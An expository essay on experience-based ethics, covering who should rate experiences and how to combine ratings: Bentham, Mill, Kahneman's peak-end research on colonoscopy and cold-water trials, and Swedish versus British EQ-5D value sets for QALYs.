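# Experience-based ethics: who evaluates, and how to combine the evaluations of many

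## What has to be decided in an experience-based evaluation

Experience-based ethics is a family of views on which actions, policies and events are better or worse because of how they make conscious beings feel, or on which those feelings are at least the main evidence of better and worse. Classical utilitarianism belongs to this family, and parts of health economics and the psychology of happiness borrow its central idea to compare treatments or policies. Anyone who applies such a view to a real decision needs numbers, or something like them, for how good or bad the experiences are. These could come from the person having the experience, the general public, a doctor or a computer program. Somebody must then combine the numbers for many people into one verdict. Two people who agree that experience is what counts can still reach opposite verdicts if they rely on different evaluators or combine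 the evaluations differently.

### Experience as ground and as evidence

The simplest version is hedonism, the theory that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham based his ethics on it in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Under his principle of utility, we approve or disapprove of an action according to whether it appears to tend to increase or reduce the happiness of "the party whose interest is in question". When that party is a community, Bentham takes its interest to be the sum of its members' interests, because he regards a community as a fictitious body.

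Bentham listed seven features of a pleasure or pain to use in estimating an action's tendency. Open Book Publishers' *Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter, gives them as intensity, duration, certainty, remoteness in time, fecundity (how likely the pleasure is to generate others), purity (whether pain comes with it) and extent (the number of people who share in it). The list mixes facts about feelings, forecasts and a count of people. Whoever has a feeling is well placed to report its intensity, but a doctor or statistician may know much more than the patient about how certain or remote a future feeling is.

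Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* argues that feelings have this authority because pleasure is intrinsically good by definition. In her view, a scientist who tried to list every quality in human experience would find two that she could describe only as "good" and "bad", and without them nobody would have a concept of intrinsic value. If that is right, anyone in pain is observing a moral fact. The philosopher Sharon Street holds instead that the badness of pain depends on the attitude of the creature that has it. Rawlette replies that some patients on morphine, or after a lobotomy, feel the sensation of an injury without its badness. She argues that the missing part is a felt quality and more than a disposition to avoid the injury, because newborn babies seem to feel pain although they cannot form a plan to escape it. She also cites Paul Brand, who made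 gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors warned the patients that they were damaging a finger or a toe, but the patients carried on. This is good evidence that a warning has to hurt before people obey it, but much weaker evidence that hurting is bad by definition, because Street could accept everything Brand observed and keep her own account of why pain is bad.

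The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged in for life whatever experiences they wanted. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which suggests that something matters to them besides how life feels from the inside. A hedonist can answer that refusing is irrational, since nobody in the machine would suspect that anything was unreal (Open Book Publishers).

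Experience can also serve as a measure without being the whole of value. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) set out to measure pleasure and pain and to derive rules for adding them up, but they declined to endorse Bentham's claim that the two are our "sovereign masters". Their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion, which they thought true of some human outcomes but not all. A painful medical examination is a good candidate, and the experience machine is a weak objection there, since hardly anyone values the discomfort for being real. The drawback of this cautious version is that someone has to make the separate judgement before any measuring starts.

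### Who is affected, who evaluates and who combines

Bentham's definition specifies the party whose happiness is at stake, but not the person to whom the action "appears" to tend to increase or reduce that happiness, who may be somebody else. The affected being is the one whose life or experience an action changes. The evaluator is whoever turns experiences into a judgement of better or worse. When an action affects several beings, someone also has to combine the judgements about them, and this may be a different party again.

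In an invented example, a woman with kidney failure spends three afternoons a week on dialysis and rates her life at 7 out of 10. A taxpayer who has never been seriously ill imagines living like that and gives it a 3. The hospital's software, which a contractor fitted to thousands of old patient records, gives it a 5. All three ratings concern the same illness and the same affected being, the patient, but each comes from a different evaluator. The taxpayer is also an affected being in the funding decision, because he will help to pay for the dialysis. If his reluctance to pay influences his rating, the 3 is no longer purely about her. The software presumably feels nothing, and its rating depends on what earlier patients reported, or on whatever the records contain in place of their reports.

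To decide whether to buy another dialysis machine or do more hip replacements, the hospital still needs someone to compare the dialysis patients' numbers with those of people with bad hips. A health ministry or a committee of doctors could do this. The same software could also do it, if the hospital lets it order the waiting list. In that case the contractor who picked the formula, whom the patients have never heard of, has made a moral choice on their behalf.

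An "experiencer" is the being whose conscious experience supplies the data. The term comes from *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), where it refers to people who judge a scenario by living through a simulation of it. The patient is an experiencer of her own illness. The taxpayer is also an experiencer when he pictures dialysis and shudders, but he is experiencing his own reaction to the thought of it. Rawlette holds that the value of a state of affairs lies in the feelings people have when it actually occurs, and that it has no necessary connection with the feelings others get from thinking about it. On her view, the taxpayer's 3 counts only so far as it is a good guess at what the patient goes through.

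Such guesses agreed fairly well with patients' own ratings in a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, reported by Kahneman and colleagues. In one group of 53 patients, an observer in the room estimated each patient's discomfort every 60 seconds. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' own later ratings. The examining physicians also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings correlated at .67 with the patients'. But these correlations only measure agreement about who suffered more than whom. A physician whose ratings were half of each patient's would still have a perfect correlation, and that error would matter a great deal to a ministry weighing colonoscopies against something else. This was also an easy case, because the physicians were with the patients during the procedure.

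### Four kinds of utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome or event is for one being, or according to that being. These two can differ, and the number can also depend on when someone asks for it. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of utility.

Instant utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is at one moment, reported at that moment. It has been identified with what Bentham called intensity. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges an episode to have been. Predicted utility is how good or bad someone expects a future experience to be. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, which an observer infers from those choices.

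The dialysis patient's sessions can illustrate all four kinds of utility. During Tuesday's session, a nurse asks her every fifteen minutes how she feels, and her answers, mostly 4s with a 2 when her blood pressure drops, are instant utilities. On Friday she tells her sister that the session was a 3, which is a remembered utility. Before her first session, in the spring, she expected a 1, which is a predicted utility. When the hospital offers her a gentler machine at a clinic an hour further away and she turns it down, an economist can infer something about the decision utility she attaches to the discomfort and to the drive.

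Economists long preferred the last of these. Kahneman and colleagues give the two usual reasons: nobody can observe another person's feelings, and nobody needs to, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose the things that bring them. They answer the second reason with a story about a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock plainly hurts, but by the next morning he has forgotten it and is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His decision utilities for the two toasters are equal, although his experiences of them are very different. Few people have so bad a memory, and the story proves only that the two kinds of utility can differ. How often they do in ordinary life is an empirical question.

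Predicted utility has a different weakness, which is that people are not very good at predicting experiences. It is often the only kind available, though, because a council or a hospital usually has to decide before anyone has lived with the result. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people ate the same ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or heard the same music, repeatedly for a week, and their forecasts of whether they would come to like it more or less were poor. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest that outsiders overestimate the misery of paraplegics because they picture the tragedy of becoming paralysed and judge the years that follow by it. The taxpayer's 3 may contain a similar error about the facts of the patient's life, which better information could correct.

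Evaluating even a single afternoon requires a rule for combining the nurse's column of 4s and a 2 into one figure. Kahneman and colleagues favour adding up the values of the moments over time and call the result total utility. They are clear that this is a norm for how one ought to evaluate an episode, whereas remembered utility is a record of how people actually evaluate it.

### Welfare and moral judgement

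A person's welfare is how well their own life goes, which is different from what they think is right. Questionnaire designers can easily measure one while believing they are measuring the other.

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished narrow self-interest from two ways of taking account of other people, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). Someone acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect his own welfare, as when helping makes him feel better. Commitment does not require any effect on his own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives Sen's own example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, but if you think the torture is wrong without feeling worse off yourself, you have a commitment against it.

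This has an odd consequence for anyone adding up experiences. The sympathetic bystander's nausea counts in the sum because it is a bad experience, while the committed bystander adds nothing, despite perhaps holding the firmer moral view. A hedonist can accept this. On the hedonist's view, the torture is wrong because of what the victim feels, and a bystander's opinion doesn't make it any worse.

The economist John Harsanyi raised a more basic objection in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, and their own is secondary. A theory that people do everything for their own happiness would have to deny this, which Harsanyi called absurd. He was surely right about the parents, but his argument only counts against hedonists who make that claim about motives. A hedonist can hold that a parent's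 life goes well only so far as it feels good to the parent, and also that parents often knowingly make their own lives go worse.

Choices are a flawed measure of a person's welfare because they can also reflect concern for others. A mother who gives up a job she loves so that her son can attend a better school reveals a preference that includes her concern for him. If an evaluator counts that preference as her welfare and then adds the boy's own gain, his interests count twice.

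### Three residents and three plans

In an invented example, a council has three plans for a street with three residents. Each resident rates their daily experience under each plan from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good).

| Resident | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The residents' scores are remembered utilities if the council tried each plan for a month and asked them afterwards, and predicted utilities if they worked from drawings. Either way, each score is meant to report the resident's own welfare. Ben might think A is the right plan, because Ana is housebound and he is out all day, and still truthfully give it a 4.

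Defensible methods of evaluation give different answers about which plan is best, even when nobody has miscalculated. Ana seems to have far more at stake than either neighbour, which favours A. B is the best plan for two of the three residents. Under C, nobody falls below 5.

Before it calculates anything, the council has to decide whether the ratings should come from the residents, the town at large, or a better-informed evaluator, human or artificial. It can then ask whether Ana's 9 stands for a better day than Ben's 6 or whether Ana just gives higher marks. It has to settle this before choosing a rule for combining the ratings, because adding them up requires a common scale and a majority vote does not. The plan may also affect beings on the street who filled in no form, such as a baby at Chloe's or a dog at Ben's, and the council must decide whether to find a substitute for their ratings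 or leave them out. Last, it should test the whole procedure on cases where the right answer is fairly clear, since choices that look reasonable one at a time can still produce an absurd verdict together.

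## The individual as evaluator of their own experience

The simplest choice for the council is to let each resident evaluate their own days. Ana knows what a day indoors under plan B is like for her without inferring it. Ben and the council can only infer it from her face, words and actions. Philosophers call her advantage privileged access.

People can be wrong about their own feelings, even with privileged access to them. Ana may mistake hunger for anxiety, or stop noticing an ache she has had for years. An evaluation requires only that nobody else is better placed to say how she feels at a given moment. Feelings can also be measured even though they are private. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and pain with loudness and the felt warmth of a limb, which psychologists routinely measure although they are just as private. As a drink gets sweeter or an electric shock gets stronger,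 people's reports change in an orderly way that is similar from person to person, though two people may still use the numbers on a scale differently.

Respect for a person's authority over her own life is a separate argument, and it holds even when she is wrong. The dialysis patient who turned down the gentler machine may have misjudged how she would feel on it, but nobody would be entitled to force her to use it. Kahneman and colleagues make a similar point about consumer sovereignty, the economists' principle of deferring to people's own choices. They think their experiments weaken the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them. They consider the value of freedom, and the high risk that anyone with the power to coerce will abuse it, a sounder reason. Evidence that people misjudge their own experience is therefore a reason to be careful with their ratings,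 but it does not give anyone else the right to choose for them.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill required that anyone judging between two pleasures have experienced both. He believed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and he needed a test for quality. On his test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. It is also superior in quality if they would not give it up for any amount of the other.

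Gibbs (1986) finds the same appeal to experience in Plato, who trusts the wise to judge because only they have experienced every kind of pleasure. Both philosophers ask which pleasure is more pleasant, not which is morally better. This suits an evaluator of welfare, who must keep the two questions separate.

People often choose what looks like the lower pleasure when the higher one is available. Hales (2007) gives the example of drinkers who prefer a can of Budweiser to a glass of a much finer ale. Mill can answer that these drinkers are not competent judges. He also thought that people lose their capacity for the higher pleasures when they have no time or opportunity to enjoy them. But these replies help only if someone sets the standard for competence beforehand, such as having drunk ten glasses of each beer. Otherwise, preferring the Budweiser would itself disqualify a drinker as a judge.

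When qualified judges disagree, Mill accepts the majority's verdict. Suppose that 100 patients have tried dialysis both at home and in a clinic, and 60 prefer home. A new patient who knows nothing else about which she would like can predict that she will probably prefer home too. But the majority's preference is no reason to tell the other 40 that they are mistaken about their own experience, since the most likely explanation is that home is more pleasant for some people and the clinic for others.

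Mill's test is harder to apply when one of the experiences has changed the judge. A woman who has spent ten years learning to listen to string quartets now hears pop songs differently because of that training. She can say what the songs are like for her today, but she may no longer know what they were like for her at fifteen, or what they are like for anyone without the training. The test works best for brief experiences that change the judge little, but Mill wanted to use it on whole ways of life.

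### From moments to a total

A person can also rate the same experience differently at different times. The dialysis patient gave mostly 4s during Tuesday's session, but by Friday she rated it a 3. She had privileged access to how she felt during the session, but by Friday she was relying on memory. The 1997 theory of Kahneman and colleagues treats the Tuesday reports as authoritative and derives an evaluation of the whole session from them.

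The theory starts from a utility profile, which assigns a level of instant utility to every moment of an episode. Pleasant moments get positive numbers, unpleasant moments get negative numbers, and neutral moments get zero. Without a fixed zero, nobody could say whether ten extra minutes made an episode better or worse. Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise the neutral point, as they do with temperature. Someone who puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold.

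Three assumptions then connect the profile to a total:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. If a profile has two parts and a part with higher total utility replaces one of them, the total for the whole goes up.

Given a technical condition about continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that these assumptions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

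∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero the value zero. In practice, the evaluator converts each moment's rating into a value, multiplies it by how long the moment lasts and adds up the results.

The third assumption matters most, because it means that a stretch of experience contributes the same amount whatever comes before or after it. Kahneman and colleagues apply this assumption to feelings. It would be implausible for activities, since a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis, but the tiredness from the tennis already appears as lower instant utility during the walk. Only the time spent at each level of feeling therefore affects the total, so a week that gets steadily better has the same total as one with the same feelings in reverse.

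The function v is needed because ratings may show only which moments are worse, not by how much. In raw ratings, ten minutes at −6 total −60 and 25 minutes at −3 total −75, so the longer episode is worse. But if a −6 is three times as bad as a −3, we could set v(−3) at −1 and v(−6) at −3. The totals would then be −30 and −25, and the shorter episode would be worse. Adding up the raw ratings requires replacing the third assumption with the assumption that raising instant utility by the same constant, for equally long, in two profiles never changes which of them is better. This is demanding because it treats the step from −6 to −5 as worth exactly as much as the step from −1 to 0.

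Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a course of painful daily injections to argue that suffering can be added up. If nine injections differ from seven only by the pain of two injections, then the suffering in the whole course is the sum of the pain from each injection. If the patient gets used to the needle, the later injections add less to the sum.

When pleasure and pain are added up over time, an hour of pleasure and four hours of pain have a positive total only if the pleasure was, on average, more than four times as strong as the pain. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction are giving too little weight to their hours of pain.

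### How people remember an episode

According to the peak-end rule, the average of how people felt at an episode's most intense moment and at its end predicts fairly well how they evaluate it afterwards. How long the episode lasted makes little difference, a pattern psychologists call duration neglect, so these evaluations are quite different from a sum of how each moment felt.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people judged a stranger's discomfort from a list of ratings, supposedly recorded every five minutes during an experience such as listening to loud drilling. One list read 2, 5, 8 and another read 2, 5, 8, 4, with higher numbers meaning more discomfort. If each rating stands for five minutes, the first episode adds up to 75 and the second to 95, so the second is worse. No choice of v could make it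 better, because it contains the whole first episode plus five minutes at 4. But the peak-end average is 8 for the first episode and 6 for the second, so the peak-end rule ranks the first as worse. The people in the study also judged the longer episode much less unpleasant.

The cold-water experiment in the same paper tested whether people would make this choice for themselves. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half had the short trial first. Each man then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. These included 17 of the 21 men whose continuous discomfort ratings had dropped by at least two points on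 a 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds, and 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without these ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

This is close to a laboratory version of Mill's test. Every judge had just experienced both options, the options were brief, and most judges chose the one with more pain.

Hospital patients remember pain in much the same way. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded the pain of 154 people during a colonoscopy and 133 during lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients' later judgements of total pain reflected how much it hurt at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. For the colonoscopies, Kahneman and colleagues report that patients' overall ratings had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average but only .03 with duration,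 although the examinations lasted from four minutes to more than an hour.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman then ran a randomised trial with 682 outpatients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For 337 of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The patients did not know which version they were getting, and the staff learned it only in the final stage. Patients with the longer ending reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, against 4.9 in the other group. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others.

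The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings. Armitage (2025) writes in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that return rates were significantly higher, without qualification, which is more than the trial can support.

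The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will prefer a greater total of pain, because its two groups suffered about equally on these measurements. The modified procedures lasted slightly longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), but their average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying duration by average pain gives roughly 97 for the modified procedures and 99 for the others. The trial does show that a gentler ending leaves a better memory.

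In the same trial, patients' memories partly reflected their average pain during the procedure, which correlated with remembered discomfort at .56, higher than the peak (.44) or the last three minutes (.33) alone. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from many studies and found that the peak-end average predicted people's evaluations about as well as the overall average did. Duration had almost no effect. People seem to remember an episode's intensity fairly well but its duration badly. Memory may therefore be adequate for comparing two half-hour procedures, but not for comparing a ten-minute procedure with an hour-long one.

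### Faulty memory or a wider idea of value

Kahneman and colleagues have good grounds for calling the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. Most of the men said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false because it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one. Nobody mentioned any benefit of the extra 30 seconds. When people choose between side-by-side descriptions of a long and a short episode, they almost always pick the one with less pain.

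A preference for a good ending is not always a mistake. Someone might prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even if both contain the same feelings, without making any error of memory. Vincent van Gogh might have chosen his life of struggle and painting over a more comfortable one without any pictures. The 1997 theory allows for this, because it applies only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant measure.

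A later criticism is that hardly any episode meets the conditions for that judgement. The rating would have to capture everything the person felt at the time, but a colonoscopy patient who reports only pain may also be feeling fear, hope or curiosity. The episode would also have to leave the rest of her life unchanged. A colonoscopy rarely does, since a patient who remembers it as less unpleasant may be more willing to return, and the next examination may find a cancer early. Her total would then have to cover the rest of her life, and three extra minutes of mild discomfort might well increase it.

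I think the criticism is strong for colonoscopies but weak for the cold water, because very little in the men's later lives depended on which hand had spent longer in the tub.

It is also compatible with adding up feelings, and is mainly an objection to ending the record too early. Van Gogh is the harder case, because a longer record of his feelings might still leave out what he cared about.

A doctor who knows about the peak-end rule has to decide which of a patient's preferences to follow. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain for a better memory, although most of those who had tried both versions of a procedure would choose the longer one again. Armitage argues that doctors must not prolong a procedure without telling patients, because patients would consider the extra pain important. Telling them might spoil the effect, but the 2003 trial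 did not test this.

### Forecasts, adaptation and transformation

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings affective forecasts, and many have concluded that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, found that young academics expected their tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but those who had already been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. Kahneman and colleagues add that most people are surprised to learn that lottery winners are not especially happy.

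The best reply is that some of this error comes from how the questions are worded. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that people asked to forecast their feelings think about the event, but are often asked later how they feel in general. When both questions are about feelings toward the event, people predict the intensity much better. A forecast of how bad a refusal will feel may be quite accurate, yet poorly predict how the person will feel on an ordinary day two years later.

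People who adapt to bad conditions raise a different problem, because their reports may be sincere and accurate. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has shaped those wants. Amartya Sen argues that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on happiness understates their deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

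A hedonist can reply that the women's moments may have been worse than their general attitude suggested. Someone who has stopped complaining about hunger may still report feeling hungry and tired at four in the afternoon. If a woman really did feel well all day, the hedonist has to accept that her life was going better than it looked, but can add that clean water would probably improve it further. This reply is more convincing for the water than for the programme, which may have made the women feel worse at first. Sen and Nussbaum would count what the women were able to do and be as well as how they felt. But not all adaptation is suspect. Nussbaum accepts that a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird is no worse off. An evaluator who dismisses poor people's contentment also overrules people whom officials seldom consult.

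L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as having a first child. Paul argues that a woman cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and that becoming one may change what she cares about. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, which all existing vampires recommend. They are competent judges in Mill's sense because they have experienced both lives, but they may prefer being vampires only because becoming one changed their preferences.

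One reply is that a person can have evidence about how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that she assign probabilities to the different utilities she might come to have, and she can use other parents' reports to estimate them. The problem is also less serious for a theory based on instant utility than for one based on preferences, since the former counts the parent's feelings whether or not her earlier self would have valued them. Paul worries that a woman who decides on such evidence sets her own perspective aside and chooses as she might for a stranger. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

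### What to ask, and when

The best way to find out how an episode felt is to ask the person during it. Researchers can do this over weeks with a beeper that prompts people at intervals to record how they feel. This method is expensive, and questions that are too narrow will leave out part of the experience. For example, a nurse who asks only about pain will miss that the patient is also bored and afraid of the needle.

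Asking people about an experience afterwards is easier than asking them during it, but the questions should come soon. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the peak and the end of an event lost their influence on people's judgements between three and seven weeks later, as people relied more on what they knew about that kind of event. The wording of the question also matters. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people in everyday life. They found that peaks and endings disproportionately influenced later judgements, but that the size of this influence depended on whether the question was global or specific. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average,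 so that the evaluator can multiply the two.

Asking people to forecast how they will feel is the riskiest option. The council can reduce the risk by trying each plan for a month and messaging Ana, Ben and Chloe at random times of day to ask how they feel. If it can only show them drawings, it should look for a housebound person on a street that already has something like plan A and ask how their previous day went. It should also ask Ana which plan she wants and record her answer separately from her ratings, because she may want plan B for Ben's and Chloe's sake even though she would dread every day of it.

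## Society as evaluator: the case of health

A national health service has to compare treatments for thousands of illnesses, and nobody has had more than a few of them. Health agencies have therefore had to decide, in writing, whose judgement of an illness counts. Sweden prefers the judgement of people living with the illness, while Britain asks the general public to imagine having it.

### From a questionnaire to a QALY

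Both countries compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Economists give each state of health a utility on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, then multiply that utility by the number of years a patient spends in that state. Four years at a utility of 0.5 make 2 QALYs, the same as two years in full health.

A treatment's cost per QALY is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with the care patients would otherwise get. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether treatments offer the English health service value for money, has raised its threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026).

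The states of health come from a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers to each question, giving 243 possible states, and the newer one offers five, giving 3,125. These answers describe a patient's problems without putting a number on how bad they are. That number comes from a value set, which NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes as a mathematical model that converts each set of answers into a utility.

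Researchers in both countries have built value sets with a method called time trade-off. They ask a person to imagine ten years in some state of health, followed by death, and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven years, the state is worth 0.7. In the British version, people can also judge a state to be worse than being dead, which gives it a negative value. Nobody could value hundreds of states in one sitting, so each person values a few, and the researchers use all the answers to estimate how much each kind of health problem lowers a state's value.

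### Whose values, and of which state

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) separates the question of who values health states from the question of whether they value their own state or one described to them. People usually describe the dispute as one between patients and the public, which conflates the two questions.

| | A described state | Their own current state |
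|---|---|---|
| General public | British value sets | Swedish value set |
| Patients | Patients value states they may never have been in | Patients with one disease value their own health |

The Swedish value set, like the British ones, comes from the general public. But the Swedish respondents valued their own health, so the set's values for arthritis come from Swedes who have arthritis. Much of the older research compared patients valuing their own state with members of the public valuing a described one, so it changed both who did the valuing and whether they were valuing their own state.

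People who value their own health by time trade-off are still stating a preference rather than reporting how their health feels. A woman who has had lung disease for twenty years knows that state from daily experience, but she must imagine full health, which may be as hard for her as imagining lung disease is for her neighbour. She must also imagine ten more years without any change, followed by her death. Brazier and colleagues conclude that her answer is a decision utility, so they avoid the popular label "experience-based utility".

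Ratings like those the nurse collected during dialysis would be closer to experience itself, but they have no fixed relation to being dead. A health service cannot infer from a run of 4s out of 10 whether the patient would give up a year of life to be free of dialysis, and it needs that rate of exchange between quality and length of life to calculate QALYs.

### The Swedish value set

Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) decides which medicines the state subsidises. In its guidance, it has long preferred values from "persons in the health condition in question" to averages from people imagining that condition. New guidelines took effect on 1 October 2026. *TLV update* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Quantify Research, describes them as mainly consolidating existing practice and "not a methodological reset". In its consultation draft, TLV also said that it already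 applied its starting points for assessing economic evaluations. It therefore probably still prefers experience-based values.

*Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) provides the numbers needed to act on this preference. It uses postal health surveys from the Scania region in 2004 and Stockholm County in 2006. Respondents filled in the EQ-5D and then marked, on a line from 0 to 10 years, how much time in full health would be worth ten years in their present state. The surveys produced 45,477 usable answers to this question.

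Their final model starts at 0.969 for someone who reports no problems and subtracts an amount for each problem. Moderate difficulty with mobility subtracts 0.067, moderate difficulty with usual activities 0.101, and moderate pain 0.035. A dialysis patient with only those three problems would have a value of about 0.77. Severe anxiety or depression subtracts 0.208, more than severe problems in any other dimension. The model subtracts a further 0.043 if any problem is severe.

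In the Swedish set, subtracting the values for every severe problem leaves about 0.34 for the worst state the questionnaire can describe. The older British set puts the same state at −0.594, well below zero, the value of being dead. Swedish patients' knowledge of their own lives can explain only part of this difference. The Swedish line stopped at zero, so nobody could report that their own state was worse than being dead.

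The Swedish surveys also include few people with the most severe problems. Only 148 of the 243 health states appeared, and of about 49,000 respondents, 50 reported severe problems with mobility and 198 with self-care. Severe self-care problems came out as less bad than moderate ones, which makes no sense, so Burström and colleagues merged the two levels. Brazier and colleagues add that the people most hurt by their illness may be the least able or willing to fill in such a survey. If so, the estimated values are too high. The Swedish figure for moderate pain, which over 22,000 respondents reported, is much more trustworthy.

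Asking more people at random would be a slow way to find enough people in rare health states. Brazier and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that finding 200 people in one of the newer questionnaire's rarer states could require screening a million. They suggest seeking out people in chosen states instead, which would require interviewers who can reach severely disabled people.

### Which way the gap runs

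People living with an illness usually rate that state of health higher than people imagining it do, but there are important exceptions. Brazier and colleagues report a study by Mann and colleagues of 3,376 patients with eight conditions. The patients' own ratings gave more weight to anxiety and depression, and less to pain and mobility, than the general public's valuations of described states did. In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) describe a similar pattern in their group's unpublished data. The public overestimated how much problems with mobility and self-care would affect a person's life, and underestimated the effect of anxiety and depression.

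Little and colleagues compared value sets built from 2,032 Germans' ratings of their own health and 6,870 Europeans' ratings of described states. Pain or discomfort mattered most in the Germans' ratings. In a larger American study that Brazier and colleagues also cite, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues found that usual activities mattered most in 74,277 patients' ratings of their own health, while self-care and pain mattered most when the general public rated described states. The studies differ on which problems matter most to the people who have them, but raising all public values a little would be a poor correction. If the public underestimates the effect of depression, raising its value would move it even further from what depressed people report.

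These differences affect funding because a treatment's measured benefit can depend on the gap between the values of two health states, as well as on how high either value is.

### One treatment, two prices

In a hypothetical example, a treatment costs £60,000 and improves a patient's health for ten years without lengthening her life. The public values her untreated state at 0.4 and her treated state at 0.8, so the gain is 0.4 × 10, or 4 QALYs, at £15,000 per QALY. People who have lived in the two states value them at 0.7 and 0.85, so the gain is only 1.5 QALYs, at £40,000 per QALY. The treatment therefore meets a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY on public values but not on experience-based ones.

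Now suppose another treatment adds ten years of life in the untreated state and does nothing else. This is worth 4 QALYs (0.4 × 10) on public values and 7 (0.7 × 10) on experience-based values. If the treatment costs £160,000, that is £40,000 per QALY on public values and about £22,900 on experience-based values, so the earlier verdicts are reversed. Experience-based values can therefore disadvantage a patient who wants relief and favour one who wants to stay alive, even when both have the same illness.

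Something similar has just happened in Britain without any change of evaluator. NICE requires values from a representative sample of the British public, who must choose between described states. Until this year its value set was based on interviews from the early 1990s. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) replaces it with values for 102 states, based on time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults, mostly by video. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary of the study from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, each person valued ten states, in interviews held between January and September 2023. The value of the worst state, now −0.567, has barely changed, but anxiety or depression and usual activities count for more than before.

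NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, as Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports for the drug industry's British trade body. Before that decision, NICE had commissioned a recalculation of 39 past decisions:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | 12% lower |
| Other conditions, no effect on length of life | 11 | 59% higher |
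| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | 9% lower |

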